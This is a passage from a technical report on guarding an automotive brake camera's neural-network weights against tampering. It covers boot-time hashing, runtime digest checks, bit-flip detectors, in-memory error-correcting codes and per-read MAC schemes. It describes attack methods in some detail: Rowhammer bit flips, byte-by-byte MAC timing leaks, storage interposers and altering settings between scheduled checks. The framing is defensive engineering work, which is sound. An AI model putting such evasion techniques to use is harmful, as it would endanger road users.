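The sequence above is secure boot, which stops when a check fails. In measured boot, each stage computes the next one's digest, records it in protected hardware and then runs the next stage whatever the digest is. Another computer can request the record later and determine how to respond.

A camera with a TPM could record the digests in the TPM's registers. For devices too small for a TPM, Budak, Safieh and colleagues (2026) use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) in *An Efficient Secure Boot Mechanism Leveraging DICE as a Use Case*. DICE needs only read-only memory and a secret that the chip can lock away after use. The boot code combines this secret with the digest of the next program to produce a new value, which the device can use as evidence in an attestation. If someone changes the program, the value changes too, and the attestation fails the other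 computer's check.

With measured boot alone, an altered model would run. The car would be safe only if the brake controller requested the camera's record, compared its digests with the correct ones and ignored the camera's output when they differed. But the brake controller could use information that the camera might not have, such as a newer list of withdrawn releases.

A device can both block its own output after a failed check and record the digests, as the design by Budak and colleagues does. The camera should block its own output so that its safety doesn't depend on a check by another computer. The brake controller can still use the recorded digests, as can investigators after a crash.

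### How long the check takes

The time needed to hash a file is its size divided by the hashing rate. At 25 MB/s, the camera's 25 MB model takes 1 second, and at 100 MB/s it takes 0.25 seconds. Measured rates for vehicle HSMs are closer to 25 MB/s.

*Prevention of Controller Area Network (CAN) Attacks on Electric Autonomous Vehicles* compares five methods of checking software on the HSM in an Infineon AURIX TC399, a chip in the control unit of an electric autonomous vehicle. The fastest was AES-CMAC, at 26.07 ms per megabyte, or about 38 MB/s. Checking the camera's model at that rate would take 0.65 seconds. On NXP's S32K3, however, AES-CMAC is the slowest method in the data sheet and SHA-256 is the fastest, so a designer has to measure the methods' speed on the chip they plan to use.

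Hashing without a dedicated circuit is far slower. Budak and colleagues started a 50 KB program on a 96 MHz microcontroller, the LPC55S69. With their faster method, start-up took 89.0 ms when software computed the SHA-256 digest and 15.2 ms when a hashing circuit did. The 73.8 ms difference suggests that software on this chip would need about 37 seconds to hash 25 MB.

Some chips accelerate one hash function in hardware but not another. In the forum post *why RSA RsaPkcs1v15VerSrv take too long time*, zhurui reported that an S32K344 took 500 ms to verify 64 KB of code with SHA-512, which the chip does not accelerate. Switching to SHA-256 solved the problem. A single forum post is weak evidence for the exact figure, but it would be easy to choose a hash function that the chip does not accelerate.

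The table extends these measurements to the camera in a straight line:

| Chip and method | Time for 25 MB | Amount checked in 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| S32K3 HSM, SHA-256 | 0.54 s | 4.6 MB |
| AURIX TC399 HSM, AES-CMAC | 0.65 s | 3.8 MB |
| S32K3 HSM, AES-CMAC | 4.2 s | 0.6 MB |
| LPC55S69 processor, SHA-256 in software | About 37 s | About 70 KB |
| S32K344, SHA-512 without a circuit | Over 3 minutes | About 13 KB |

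The operating system, inference code and libraries also need checking. If they take up another 8 MB, the AURIX HSM needs a further 0.21 seconds to check them. The HSM's own firmware also takes time to start. In *Secure Boot added time*, a forum thread begun by hejonas, NXP's support staff advise adding its start-up time to the verification time.

Published limits are much shorter. The AURIX paper states that vehicle controllers typically must be able to receive messages over CAN, the network that connects a car's controllers, within 50 to 100 ms of booting. According to Renesas' *Secure Boot Introduction*, embedded devices often have to be working within milliseconds, so checking all the software at once is rarely practical. None of the chips in the table could check the camera's model in 100 ms.

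However, the camera can receive messages without its model. It could join the network within 100 ms, report that automatic braking isn't ready yet, and finish checking the model about half a second later, probably before the car has left its parking space.

A reset while the car is moving is more difficult. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Secure Boot Implementation for Hard Real-Time Powertrain System* for an engine controller, which has to restart and get back in step with an engine that is still turning. They suggest, among other things, splitting the work between processor cores. If the brake camera resets at 130 km/h, the car travels about 24 metres while the AURIX HSM checks the model, and further while everything else starts.

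### Replacing the signature with a MAC

Budak and colleagues save time by verifying the new program's signature only once, when a device first starts after an update. The device then computes a MAC over the program's digest, using a key that comes from a secret in the chip's fuses, and stores the MAC beside the program. At later starts, it checks only the MAC.

With a 2,048-bit RSA signature and the hashing circuit, this reduced the start-up time from 107.8 to 15.2 ms. The first start took slightly longer than before, at 113.2 ms. With software hashing, the time fell from 182.6 to 89.0 ms. Both reductions were about 93 ms and hardly changed with larger programs, because the device still has to hash the whole program every time.

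That is most of the start-up time for a 50 KB program, but a small part of it for a 25 MB model. The S32K3's HSM performs the public-key step faster than Budak's microcontroller, so the camera would save only about 0.03 seconds with RSA and 0.12 seconds with a 521-bit elliptic-curve signature.

The way the HSM computes the MAC makes a bigger difference. By default, NXP's HSM hashes a memory region with SHA-256 and then computes the MAC over the 32-byte digest. For the camera, this would shorten an AES-CMAC check from 4.2 seconds to little more than the 0.54 seconds that SHA-256 takes.

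On the AURIX chip, where AES-CMAC is faster than hashing, the reverse substitution helps. The researchers replaced the hash inside an elliptic-curve signature with an AES-CMAC value, which made the check 19% faster. But the signer then needs the secret MAC key, so the manufacturer would again have to guard keys for the whole fleet.

The device in Budak's design checks the model file's MAC instead of its signature at start-up. If the MAC doesn't match, the device checks the signature. An old release would pass the signature check, so the device must also compare the release number with its protected counter before it accepts the file and stores a new MAC.

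The other risk is a timing leak. If a program compares two MACs byte by byte and stops at the first difference, it takes slightly longer for each correct byte. An attacker who can time many attempts could find a 16-byte MAC in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2^128. Fedai modelled such a leak in the simulated chip and found that an attacker could use it to break a keyed digest one byte at a time. Public-key signatures didn't have this weakness, since verifying them requires no secret. The usual remedy for a MAC is to compare every byte, even after finding a difference.

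### Starting the rest of the camera first

A device can also start some of its software before the HSM has finished checking it. NXP's *Getting Started with CSEc Security Module* lists this parallel mode for the older S32K1 chips, alongside two sequential modes. Parallel checking is less secure because unverified software is already running and might interfere with its own check.

On the S32K3, a designer can postpone some checks until after the main processors have started. If one of these checks fails, the HSM can no longer hold a processor in reset, but it can still reset the whole chip or disable keys.

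Disabling a key is enough for the brake camera. The camera would verify all its code before running it, postpone only the check on the weights, and keep the key for brake messages disabled until that check passes. The operating system could then start and the image sensor warm up while the TEE hashes the model. No detection would carry a valid MAC until the digest matched. This should be as safe as checking everything first, provided that no program parses the model file before the check passes, because a malformed file could exploit a bug in the parser.

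A weaker version checks the memory after start-up and applies the result only at the next start. Kaster, Ma and colleagues (2021) report in *Sliced secure boot* that safety architectures push designers towards this version. If an attacker altered the camera's model while the car was parked, the car would run the altered model for one whole journey before the check took effect.

### Checking a random sample

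The remaining way to save time is to read only part of the file. Suppose the model has n blocks, one of them has changed, and the camera picks k different blocks at random. Every block is equally likely to be in the sample, so the chance of picking the changed one is k/n, and the chance of missing it is

1 − k/n.

The camera's model has 6,104 blocks of 4 KB. If the camera reads 610 of them, about 10%, the AURIX HSM needs only 65 ms, but the camera misses a single changed block 90% of the time. To catch it 99% of the time, the camera would have to read 99% of the model.

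Larger changes are easier to find. If c blocks have changed, the chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − k/n)^c:

| Changed blocks | Chance that a 10% sample misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| All 6,104 | 0% |

Sampling therefore works well against someone who installs a different model, since retraining changes nearly every block, but badly against the one-bit backdoor, which changes only one. If the camera picks a new sample at each start, the chance that every sample has missed the altered block falls to about 10% after 22 starts, by which time the driver has made 22 journeys with the altered model.

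The camera should never sample its settings file or biases, since the AURIX HSM could check both completely in about 3 ms.

Several groups have developed sampling for vehicle controllers, mainly to check program memory. *Accelerated Secure Boot for Real-Time Embedded Safety Systems* (Nasser, Gumise and Ma, 2019) describes a method that checks a sample of the memory first so that the controller can start, then checks the whole memory and prepares a new sample for the next start. The full check catches changes that the sample missed. The researchers used simulations to estimate how often the sample catches a change, and measured the method's speed on a vehicle chip with an HSM. Their code, *Authenticated Boot Acceleration Algorithm* (Nasser and Gumise, 2019), includes three ways to choose the sample: whole blocks at random, one piece from each block, or two pieces from each block.

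Kaster and colleagues also divide memory into slices, each made up of one small piece from every block, and store a fingerprint for each slice. Slices make changes to neighbouring bytes easier to detect. Suppose each block has ten pieces and an attacker changes four pieces of one block. These pieces belong to four different slices, so checking one slice at random finds the change 40% of the time. Reading a random tenth of the blocks would find it only 10% of the time.

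On five microcontrollers, their method made the check 9 times faster in one chip family and 23 times faster in the other, so it could finish before the controller started its normal work. They claim that checking a sample offers enough protection where a full check isn't feasible, not that it protects as well as a full check. In *Sliced Secure Boot*, Kaster and Ma (2023) describe a later version that chooses one fingerprint at random at each start.

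All these methods depend on the attacker not knowing which parts of the file the device will read, because an attacker who knew could change a different part. *Accelerated Secure Boot for Embedded Controllers* (2023), a European patent application, describes deriving the selection from a pseudo-random number generator and keeping it secret on the device.

Sampling seems to offer little for the brake camera, because it would make automatic braking available only about 0.6 seconds sooner, when the car is usually standing still. It would be most useful after a reset on the road, when the camera could check a sample, restore automatic braking and complete the full check immediately afterwards.

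### The gap between checking and using

A camera can verify its model and still run a different one if it reads the file from storage twice, once to check its hash and again to load the weights into working memory. An attacker who replaces the file between the two reads gets an altered model past the check. The interval between checking data and using it is the check-to-use gap.

An attacker with access to the circuit board could avoid the need for good timing by replacing the storage chip with a device that supplies the approved file on the first read and an altered file on the second. The camera would detect nothing unusual in either read.

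The right order is to copy the file into protected memory, hash that copy and run the model from it. The camera reads storage only once, so a later change to the file has no effect until the next start. The details matter, though:

- The camera has to block other components from writing to the memory before it starts copying. If it sets the IOMMU afterwards, another component could change the weights during the check.
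- If the camera decompresses or rearranges the weights after hashing them, trusted code has to do that work, and the result has to stay in protected memory.
- If the chip that runs the model makes its own copy in ordinary memory, the gap opens again.

Operating systems can cause the same problem without an attacker. Many programs use memory mapping, in which the operating system loads pieces of a file as the program needs them. The operating system may discard a piece when memory runs short and reread it from storage later. A camera that maps its model file could therefore hash good weights at start-up and load altered ones an hour into the journey.

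NXP's HSM can copy data before verifying it, which is the right order. The designer can specify the destination address for each region. NXP warns that when the data is in external flash, the main processor must not write to that flash during the check.

### What a single check leaves assumed

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) applies these ideas on a server. The system lets people who don't trust one another use a language model on private data. For example, one person could ask a question about another's medical notes without seeing them. The model runs in a TEE that combines Intel's TDX with an NVIDIA H100 graphics card in a protected mode.

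The system hashes each private input from the copy in protected memory, so the input can't be changed between the check and its use. If the data is too large to stay there, the system verifies it against the original digest whenever a program reads it. The camera couldn't verify its weights on every read. A camera that processes 30 pictures a second and uses all 25 MB of weights for each one would have to verify 750 MB every second, about 20 times what the AURIX HSM can verify.

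Duddu and He hash the model's weights only once, at start-up. This took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one of their applications, the models took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer, so hashing before every answer would have taken 20 to 30 times as long as answering. The system puts the start-up hash in the signed report for every answer.

Each report therefore proves which weights the system loaded, but not that those weights are still unchanged. If a bit flips an hour later, the next report will still contain the approved digest and a valid signature. The design assumes that the TEE keeps the weights unchanged after loading. This assumption is reasonable against malicious software, but less so against someone who can attach an interposer to the server's memory. Duddu and He trust the hardware makers and exclude side-channel attacks from their scope.

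The same assumption would have to hold for the brake camera, which has weaker hardware and often no encrypted memory. A car may run for ten hours after a check that took less than a second. The start-up check would miss an attack like CoarseHammer, which flips bits in working memory, if the attack came after the camera had loaded its model.

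## Checking the model while it runs

To catch changes after start-up, the camera can hash the weights in working memory at regular intervals throughout the journey, and the HSM can compare each digest with the one in the reference certificate. The weights can still change between checks, so the engineers need to know how long an altered model could control the brakes.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

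Suppose the camera starts a check every T seconds, each check takes h seconds, and the car then needs s seconds to switch to a safer mode. The worst time for a change is just after a check has read the first block of the model. That check has already passed the altered block, so it finishes without finding anything. The next check starts T seconds after the previous one and needs h seconds to complete the digest:

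worst-case delay = T + h + s

If the model is checked every second, hashing takes 0.25 seconds (25 MB at 100 MB/s), and restoring the files takes 0.002 seconds, as it did on the QCar, the worst-case delay is 1.252 seconds. In that time, the altered model processes about 37 pictures at 30 pictures a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs only about 14 metres to stop from that speed, so the camera could miss a pedestrian for the whole distance the car needed to stop. The average delay is about 0.63 seconds, but a safety argument has to use the worst case.

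The delay has to fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, which engineers work out for each function and each car. Suppose they set it at 0.5 seconds for the brake camera. T could then be at most 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.002 = 0.248 seconds, but each check takes 0.25 seconds. Even if the camera starts a new check as soon as the last one ends, the delay is 0.502 seconds, slightly over the limit.

With a single digest for the whole file, the camera can't detect a change until it has read all 25 MB. If the HSM instead holds a digest for each 4 KB block, it can raise the alarm as soon as it reaches an altered block. When the checks run back to back, this reduces the worst-case delay from 2h + s to about h + s.

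| Method | Hashing rate | Worst-case delay | Pictures | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, once a second | 100 MB/s | 1.252 s | 37 | 17 m |
| Whole file, once a second | 38 MB/s | 1.652 s | 49 | 23 m |
| Whole file, back to back | 100 MB/s | 0.502 s | 15 | 7 m |
| Whole file, back to back | 38 MB/s | 1.302 s | 39 | 18 m |
| Block by block, without pause | 100 MB/s | 0.252 s | 7 | 3.5 m |
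| Block by block, without pause | 38 MB/s | 0.652 s | 19 | 9 m |

Researchers measured the slower rate on the AURIX HSM. At that rate, no method in the table meets the half-second target, and the last one occupies the HSM all the time. The checks would take even longer in a real camera, because the HSM also has to compute MACs for the brake messages.

The camera can check some parts of the model more often than others. Its settings file and biases take up only 104 KB, which the AURIX HSM can check in about 3 ms. Checking them for every picture would take about 8% of the HSM's time and would detect a changed threshold or bias within at most about 0.04 seconds, or half a metre of travel. Since the biases are the most fragile part of the model, this is probably the best use of a slow HSM.

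### What the QCar tests showed

In the QCar tests, Tsai and colleagues hashed the model and settings files every 1, 3 or 5 seconds and detected every tampering event. They spread the events over several drives, and the system kept working through repeated attacks without a restart.

The perfect score is weak evidence that the method is good, because SHA-256 gives a different digest for practically any change to a file, whatever the vehicle's speed. The system could have missed an event only if the software had failed or someone had reversed the change before the next check. The detection delay is harder to predict. In the study's only timeline, the tampering began at 25.00 seconds and the system detected it within 0.030 seconds.

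A detection time of 0.030 seconds can't be the worst case. If the model is checked every second, a change at a random moment has about a 3% chance of being detected that quickly, and if it is checked every five seconds, the chance is 0.6%. The timing of the attack may explain the result. If the checks began at zero and ran every one or five seconds, one was due at exactly 25 seconds, when the attack took place.

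The restoration time of 0.002 seconds may be too low for a car that has to reload its model's weights. Even the smallest standard YOLOv8 model takes up about 6 MB, and copying that in 0.002 seconds would require about 3 GB/s. The computer may have restored only a small settings file.

Long intervals between checks matter less for a vehicle as slow as the QCar. In the run with the stop sign, it drove at about 0.33 m/s, so it would have covered 1.7 metres in five seconds. A car at 50 km/h would cover 69 metres in that time.

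The researchers don't specify where they kept the reference digest. If it was in an ordinary file with restricted permissions, an attacker with full control of the operating system could defeat the check by replacing both the digest and the model. Hashing files also wouldn't detect a bit that Rowhammer flips in working memory, and restoring the files wouldn't repair the running model until the computer reloaded it.

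Tsai and colleagues suggest hashing only the safety-critical files in a full-size car with dozens of programs, either at staggered times or after events such as an update or a restart. Staggering the checks is sensible, but relying on events alone would be risky for the brake camera, because a flipped bit in memory doesn't trigger an event.

### How an attacker could avoid the checks

An attacker who knows the schedule can change the model just after a check and restore it before the next one. This is difficult with Rowhammer, which doesn't give much control over individual bits, but easy for malicious software that can write to the settings. For example, the software could raise the detection threshold for 0.2 seconds between checks, which would affect six pictures while every digest still matched.

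The camera can make brief changes to the model riskier for an attacker by starting one check at a random moment in each second. If the attacker can't see when the checks run, a change that lasts 0.2 seconds has about a 20% chance of being detected. After ten such changes, the attacker's chance of having escaped detection falls to about 11%. The drawback is that the gap between two checks can grow to almost two seconds.

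Malicious software might also stop the checking program, leaving no mismatched digest to detect. The HSM should therefore require regular successful checks. It can disable the key for brake messages if a set time, say 1.3 seconds, passes without one. The start-up check already controls this key, so the designer only has to add a timer.

A digest of the weights can't detect every fault. The laser attack on flash memory changes a bit only while the processor reads it and leaves the stored bit unchanged. The digest also doesn't cover the model's intermediate results, called activations, which the camera may write to the same vulnerable memory and then read back.

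### Cheaper detectors

At 38 MB/s, hashing the camera's model once a second takes up 65% of the HSM's time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect flipped bits with less work. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists two early examples from 2021. RADAR computes a checksum for each group of weights, and HASHTAG hashes selected layers.

A hash of selected layers can't detect a change in the others. Checksums can miss changes that cancel out, and a plain sum shows this most clearly. If a group contains the 8-bit weights 5 and −100, flipping the top bit of each turns them into −123 and 28. The first falls by 128 and the second rises by 128, so the sum stays the same. Random faults rarely cancel out like this, but an attacker who knows the groups can look for such pairs. Designers can make that harder by keeping the grouping secret or using a secret key.

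#### Watching the model's behaviour

*BARE-AI* describes a detector that checks a model's activations without reading its weights. It adds counters to the accelerator, the part of the chip that runs the model, to record statistics for each layer, such as how many activations are close to zero and how far their overall pattern has drifted from a stored profile of the healthy model. A small classifier, trained on healthy and attacked models, then classifies the statistics as normal or abnormal.

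How well this works depends on which bit has changed. For 32-bit floating-point weights, the results were:

| Changed bit | Correct decisions | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The detector is worst at finding changes in the fraction, but these changes damage the model least. For image classifiers with 8-bit weights, like the camera's, it detected over 95% of attacks. When the researchers flipped random bits in two image models, it detected 91.3% of single flips and 97.4% of cases with eight flips.

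False alarms are a bigger problem for a car. In the random-flip tests, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.9% to 4.2%. If the detector checked every picture separately, even the lower rate would produce nearly one false alarm a second. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about three an hour if errors in successive pictures were independent. They probably aren't, because successive pictures look much alike, so a strange scene could cause errors for several seconds. The alarm is better used to trigger an immediate digest check than to switch off automatic braking.

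The researchers also tested attackers who knew which statistics the detector uses and chose bit flips that changed those statistics as little as possible. The detector still found at least 93.8% of these attacks. That is a good result for a statistical method, although an attacker with a similar detector could test many attacks on it and use only the ones it missed. The design makes this harder by setting the thresholds separately for each device and sampling the statistics at random times.

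The hardware adds less than 4% to the accelerator's area, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to the time for each picture, or about 6% in a faster setting. The researchers calculated these figures for a small neural network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, that would go on the chip. However, they measured accuracy with a different version, which used three much larger classifiers voting together in software on a graphics card, so the smaller network may be less accurate.

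This approach could, in principle, detect a fault that lasts for a single read, because the fault still disturbs the activations. The tests altered stored weights, so they don't show whether it does.

The design also includes a repair step, which finds the layer with the most unusual statistics and replaces its extreme weights with the layer's average. In one test, this raised the accuracy of a damaged ResNet18 from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%. But for a ResNet18 that an attack had reduced to 29.3%, the paper reports a recovery to 94.1% in one place and to 46.9% in another. A repaired model also no longer matches the signed digest, and nobody has tested one on the road. Reloading the approved weights would be better for the brake camera.

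#### Hiding check bits in the weights

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) corrects errors in the weights themselves. An error-correcting code normally needs extra memory for its check bits. SANAI instead stores these in the lowest bits of weights in layers that tolerate small changes. The check bits protect the highest bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers.

In the version for language models, each group contains the top four bits of 12 weights, 48 bits in total, and has 88 hidden check bits. The code can correct up to 12 wrong bits in a group. Each weight has only one sign bit, so an attacker who flips only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors in a group, and the code can correct all of them in the protected layers.

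Error correction depended on how the weights were grouped. In a test with a lighter code that corrects four errors per group, 500 well-chosen bit flips reduced ResNet18 to 10.1% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. When neighbouring weights shared a group, 22 groups received more errors than the code could correct, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. The researchers then used a secret key to scatter the weights among the groups. With the same bits flipped, no group had more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

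The method can't protect every weight, because the hidden check bits need space. If they all go into unprotected layers, it can protect at most about 48% of the weights. When the researchers protected only 10% of a ResNet18 trained on a larger set of images, they corrected every error in that part, but errors elsewhere left the model at 1.5% accuracy. In most of the tests with random errors, they also assumed that the weights holding the check bits stayed intact.

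Rahaman and colleagues considered attackers who know the code. Twenty-six bit flips ruined an unprotected small language model. An attacker needed about 600 errors to do the same damage when the code grouped neighbouring weights in a known arrangement. When the arrangement was secret, the code repaired the model completely even after 1,300 errors. An attacker who steals the key can overload groups again, though each error has less effect.

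The correction runs in software. For hardware, the researchers designed a simpler checker that examines 16 weights at a time as the accelerator loads them and flags any error it finds. It adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator and causes no delay. It detects any single flipped bit, and correct weights always pass, so it shouldn't raise false alarms the way a statistical detector does.

The checker protects better against faults than against a capable attacker. Its code guarantees detection of up to four bit flips among the 16 weights, but five or more flips in the right places can turn one valid block into another. The design scrambles the check bits with a secret sequence, but this doesn't prevent the attack because it adds the same secret bits before and after, which leaves the attacker's flips unchanged. Finding and flipping exactly those bits with Rowhammer would be very hard,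 but malicious software that can write to the memory could do it easily, so the camera would also need a MAC or a digest.

### Authenticating every memory read

The methods described so far either leave a gap between checks or can miss some changes. Checking the weights every time the accelerator fetches them is more thorough. The chip divides memory into blocks and stores a short message authentication code (MAC), or tag, for each. Whenever a block enters the chip, the hardware recomputes its tag and compares it with the stored one.

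The tag has to depend on more than the data:

tag = MAC(key, data ‖ address ‖ version)

The tag has to cover the block's address, or an attacker could swap two blocks of weights along with their tags. It also has to cover the version, because otherwise the attacker could save a block and its tag and put them back after the chip writes new data there.

Version numbers are easy to manage for the camera's weights, which don't change during a journey and can all share one number, but activations change with every picture. A general-purpose processor has to store a version number for each block, usually in the same untrusted memory as the data, so it needs a hash tree with its root on the chip to protect those numbers. Checking one block can then require fetching several levels of the tree as well.

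#### Small and large blocks

An 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to the data the chip has to read. For the camera's 25 MB of weights, that is 3.1 MB of tags. With 512-byte blocks, the tags take up only 0.39 MB. But the accelerator has to fetch a whole block to check even a few weights, and may have to wait for all of it before it starts computing.

Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, simulated these overheads for 13 neural networks on two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU and the other on a Samsung phone chip. The networks included small and large object detectors. They compared a scheme that stores version numbers and uses a tree, as Intel's SGX does, with MGX, which works out the version numbers on the chip and needs no tree.

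| Scheme | Block size | Slowdown, server chip | Slowdown, phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, stored versions and tree | 64 bytes | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| Tags, stored versions and tree | 512 bytes | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| Tags only | 64 bytes | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Tags only | 512 bytes | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SeDA | Varies by layer | Under 1% | Almost none |

Removing the tree roughly halved the slowdown. The tree is unnecessary because a neural network reads and writes memory in a fixed order, so the chip can calculate how often it has written each block. The same group developed MGX and GuardNN, a 2022 design for running neural networks on private data. Xuan and colleagues report that GuardNN relies on a small amount of trusted hardware and software and adds little overhead.

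SeDA reduces the number of stored tags further by combining the tags of all the blocks in a layer with XOR and comparing only the result with a stored tag. A network with 50 layers then needs 50 stored tags instead of hundreds of thousands. The chip can also combine the tags of all the weights into a single tag for the model.

Combining tags with XOR can let an attacker rearrange the blocks of a layer without changing the combined tag, because XOR gives the same result in any order. Xuan and colleagues prevent this by including each block's address, version, layer and position when calculating its tag.

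Combined tags detect altered weights later. The chip must read a whole layer to complete that layer's tag, and finish processing the picture to complete the model's tag. By then, the accelerator has computed with the altered weights. This would be acceptable for the brake camera as long as it held back the detections until the tag matched. The wait would be at most a fraction of the 33 ms between pictures, compared with 1.252 seconds for periodic hashing.

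These results come from simulations of existing types of chip with extra logic, and nobody has built the complete design. They do suggest that the overhead of checking isn't a good reason to leave the camera's memory unchecked.

### SILK's three stages

Qi and colleagues designed SILK to check data early without adding much traffic. It is made for language models with 4-bit weights, and it also protects activations and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier words.

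Like SANAI, it hides check bits in the lowest bits of the weights, but it calculates them with a secret key and a cryptographic function, so they work more like a MAC. It divides the weights into 256-byte units, each of which holds 512 weights and carries a 36-bit check. The units are chained, so each check depends on the data before it as well as on its own unit, and a full 128-bit tag follows every 32 units.

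Hiding a check inside the data it protects creates a circular problem, because inserting the check changes the data. SILK avoids this by leaving a unit's lowest bits out of that unit's own check and including them in the next one. By the end of the 32 units, every bit has affected the final tag.

The hardware then gives data more freedom in three stages:

1. **Release.** The unit passes its own check and waits in a buffer on the chip.
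2. **Confirm.** The next unit also passes, or the next two or four in stricter settings. The accelerator may now compute with the data.
3. **Commit.** The full tag is correct. Results that depend on the data may now leave the chip.

If an attacker changes a weight in unit 7, that unit's check will almost certainly fail. An attacker who understands how the software chooses which bits to change can improve the odds of passing by a factor of up to about 500, which is why release alone doesn't let data into the computation. The change also alters the chain, so the attacker can't predict the check for unit 8. In the least strict setting, the chance of altered data being confirmed is about one in a billion, even after 64 failed attempts. If altered data were confirmed, the final tag would still stop the result from leaving the chip.

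Activations need a different method because the chip produces them too quickly for it to search for the least harmful bits to change. SILK uses −128, the lowest value a signed 8-bit number can hold, only as a second way to write zero. Each zero in the data can then carry one check bit without changing the result. When there aren't enough zeros, the hardware overwrites the lowest bits of a few chosen values.

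#### What it costs

When Qi and colleagues simulated a complete pass through the weights of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, SILK added 0.41% to the running time. A conventional design with a small tag for every 256-byte unit and a larger one for every 32 units added 1.95%. (The 0.41% for SANAI's checker is chip area, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

A simpler design is faster than SILK, adding only 0.25%. It starts computing at once and holds back the results until it has checked one tag per segment. SILK's advantage is that altered data almost never enters the computation. This matters when the data determines which address the chip reads next, as it often does in a language model. A vision network like the camera's reads its weights in a fixed order, so the simpler design may be enough.

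The hidden checks have little effect on the model. Qi and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts the next word. On average, it rose by less than 0.4% in each of the models with 4-bit weights, and by at most 0.02% with 8-bit weights. This depends on choosing the right bits. Putting the checks in fixed positions raised one small model's perplexity by 29.5%. Choosing the least harmful bits reduced the increase to 0.45%, and adjusting later weights to compensate cut it to 0.07%.

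SILK needs about 28% more logic than the conventional design, and together with its buffers it takes up an area equal to 25% of the small accelerator's. It is also slow at scattered reads, taking 5.3 times as long as ordinary tags to fetch one random 512-byte piece of the weights.

#### What it leaves out

Qi and colleagues say that SILK doesn't keep the model secret or protect against malicious models that somebody has approved, physical attacks, side channels or denial of service. Denial of service matters in a car because the hardware locks the key after 64 failures. An attacker who can keep corrupting memory can therefore disable the model until someone installs a new key. For the brake camera, that would mean losing automatic braking.

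The evidence comes from detailed simulations of the circuit and mathematical analysis. In the simulations, altered weights and activations never produced an output. The researchers tested successful attacks only with shortened checks of 4 to 8 bits, because an attack on a 36-bit check would take too long to succeed by chance. They also didn't test image models.

SILK would also complicate releases for the brake camera, because its hidden checks depend on a key unique to each device. Every car would have slightly different weights and a different digest, so the manufacturer could no longer sign one reference certificate for the whole release. The manufacturer would also have to prepare each car's weights separately, which takes about twice as long as ordinary quantisation with the same method. A shared key would avoid both problems, but an attacker who stole it could forge checks for every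 car.

Separate tags avoid this drawback and leave the weights exactly as the manufacturer tested them. The camera can load the signed release, verify its digest at start-up, and then compute its own tags with a random key that it discards when the driver switches off the ignition.

### Encryption doesn't replace a check

Some designs protect the model's secrecy but not its integrity. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) describes a circuit between the memory and the accelerator that decrypts the weights in 64-byte pieces as they arrive. The aim is to stop people from copying models that companies sell or license.

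Naskar copied the weights of three models from the memory of a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer whose main processor and accelerator share memory. He looked up the weights' addresses and read them with an ordinary system function. He needed root privileges but no software flaw, and recovered every byte. An attacker with the same access could probably write to those addresses too. Changing the brake camera's weights this way would bypass the start-up check, but a later digest check in a TEE would detect the change.

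Tessera encrypts the weights by combining them with a secret sequence of bits. The sequence depends on the key and the memory address, so the circuit can compute it while it waits for the data. On the Xavier, the computation took 16.8 nanoseconds in software, and fetching the data took 43.2. Naskar projects that a finished chip would reach 98.4% of the memory's full speed. He hasn't built one, and the projection leaves out some delays in real memory.

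In Tessera's encryption mode, flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit after decryption, and the circuit raises no alarm. Naskar calls this "a security-critical gap" and warns that a few flips could cause targeted errors in safety-critical systems. He considers it the most important problem to solve before anyone uses the design in a product.

He suggests a MAC for each 64-byte piece, with a hash tree whose root stays in protected hardware, but leaves the detailed design and timing for later work. The overhead could be considerable. Even without the tree, 8-byte tags would add 12.5% to the memory traffic, about eight times the 1.6% overhead that Naskar projects for encryption. Larger blocks or SeDA's combined tags would reduce this, but the circuit would then have to hold back either the weights or the results until it had checked more than one 64-byte piece.

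## Tying each output to the checked model

Suppose the camera has passed every check so far. The approved weights are in memory, their digest matches, and the HSM has unlocked the key for messages to the brakes. Malicious software on the main processor can still ignore the model, write "no detections", ask the HSM for a MAC on that message, and send both to the brake controller. The MAC is valid, and later digest checks will pass because the weights are unchanged.

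The brake controller therefore needs evidence that the approved model produced this particular output from a picture the sensor has just taken. One way to provide it is to let only trusted code use the key, and to have that code compute

tag = MAC(key, model digest ‖ settings digest ‖ counter ‖ output).

The brake controller has the expected digests and counter value. The counter stops malicious software from resending an old "no detections" output when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

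The formula is easy to implement, but the trusted code has to verify that the output came from the checked model. How it can do this depends on where the model runs.

### Inside the TEE, outside it, or both

The most obvious arrangement is to run the whole model and the code that reads the sensor in the TEE. The main obstacle on small chips is memory. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a microcontroller with 64 KB of secure working memory, which was too small for its 76 KB image classifier. The camera wouldn't have this problem, because TrustZone can protect ordinary memory on larger chips.

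Running everything in the TEE also enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must be correct for the security claim to hold. Inference libraries and sensor drivers are long programs that change from product to product. On a small chip, a bug in one of them could expose the keys and update code in the same TEE. Accelerators are also a problem, because the normal side of the chip usually controls them. A camera that had to run its model on the main processor instead might not keep up with 30 pictures a second.

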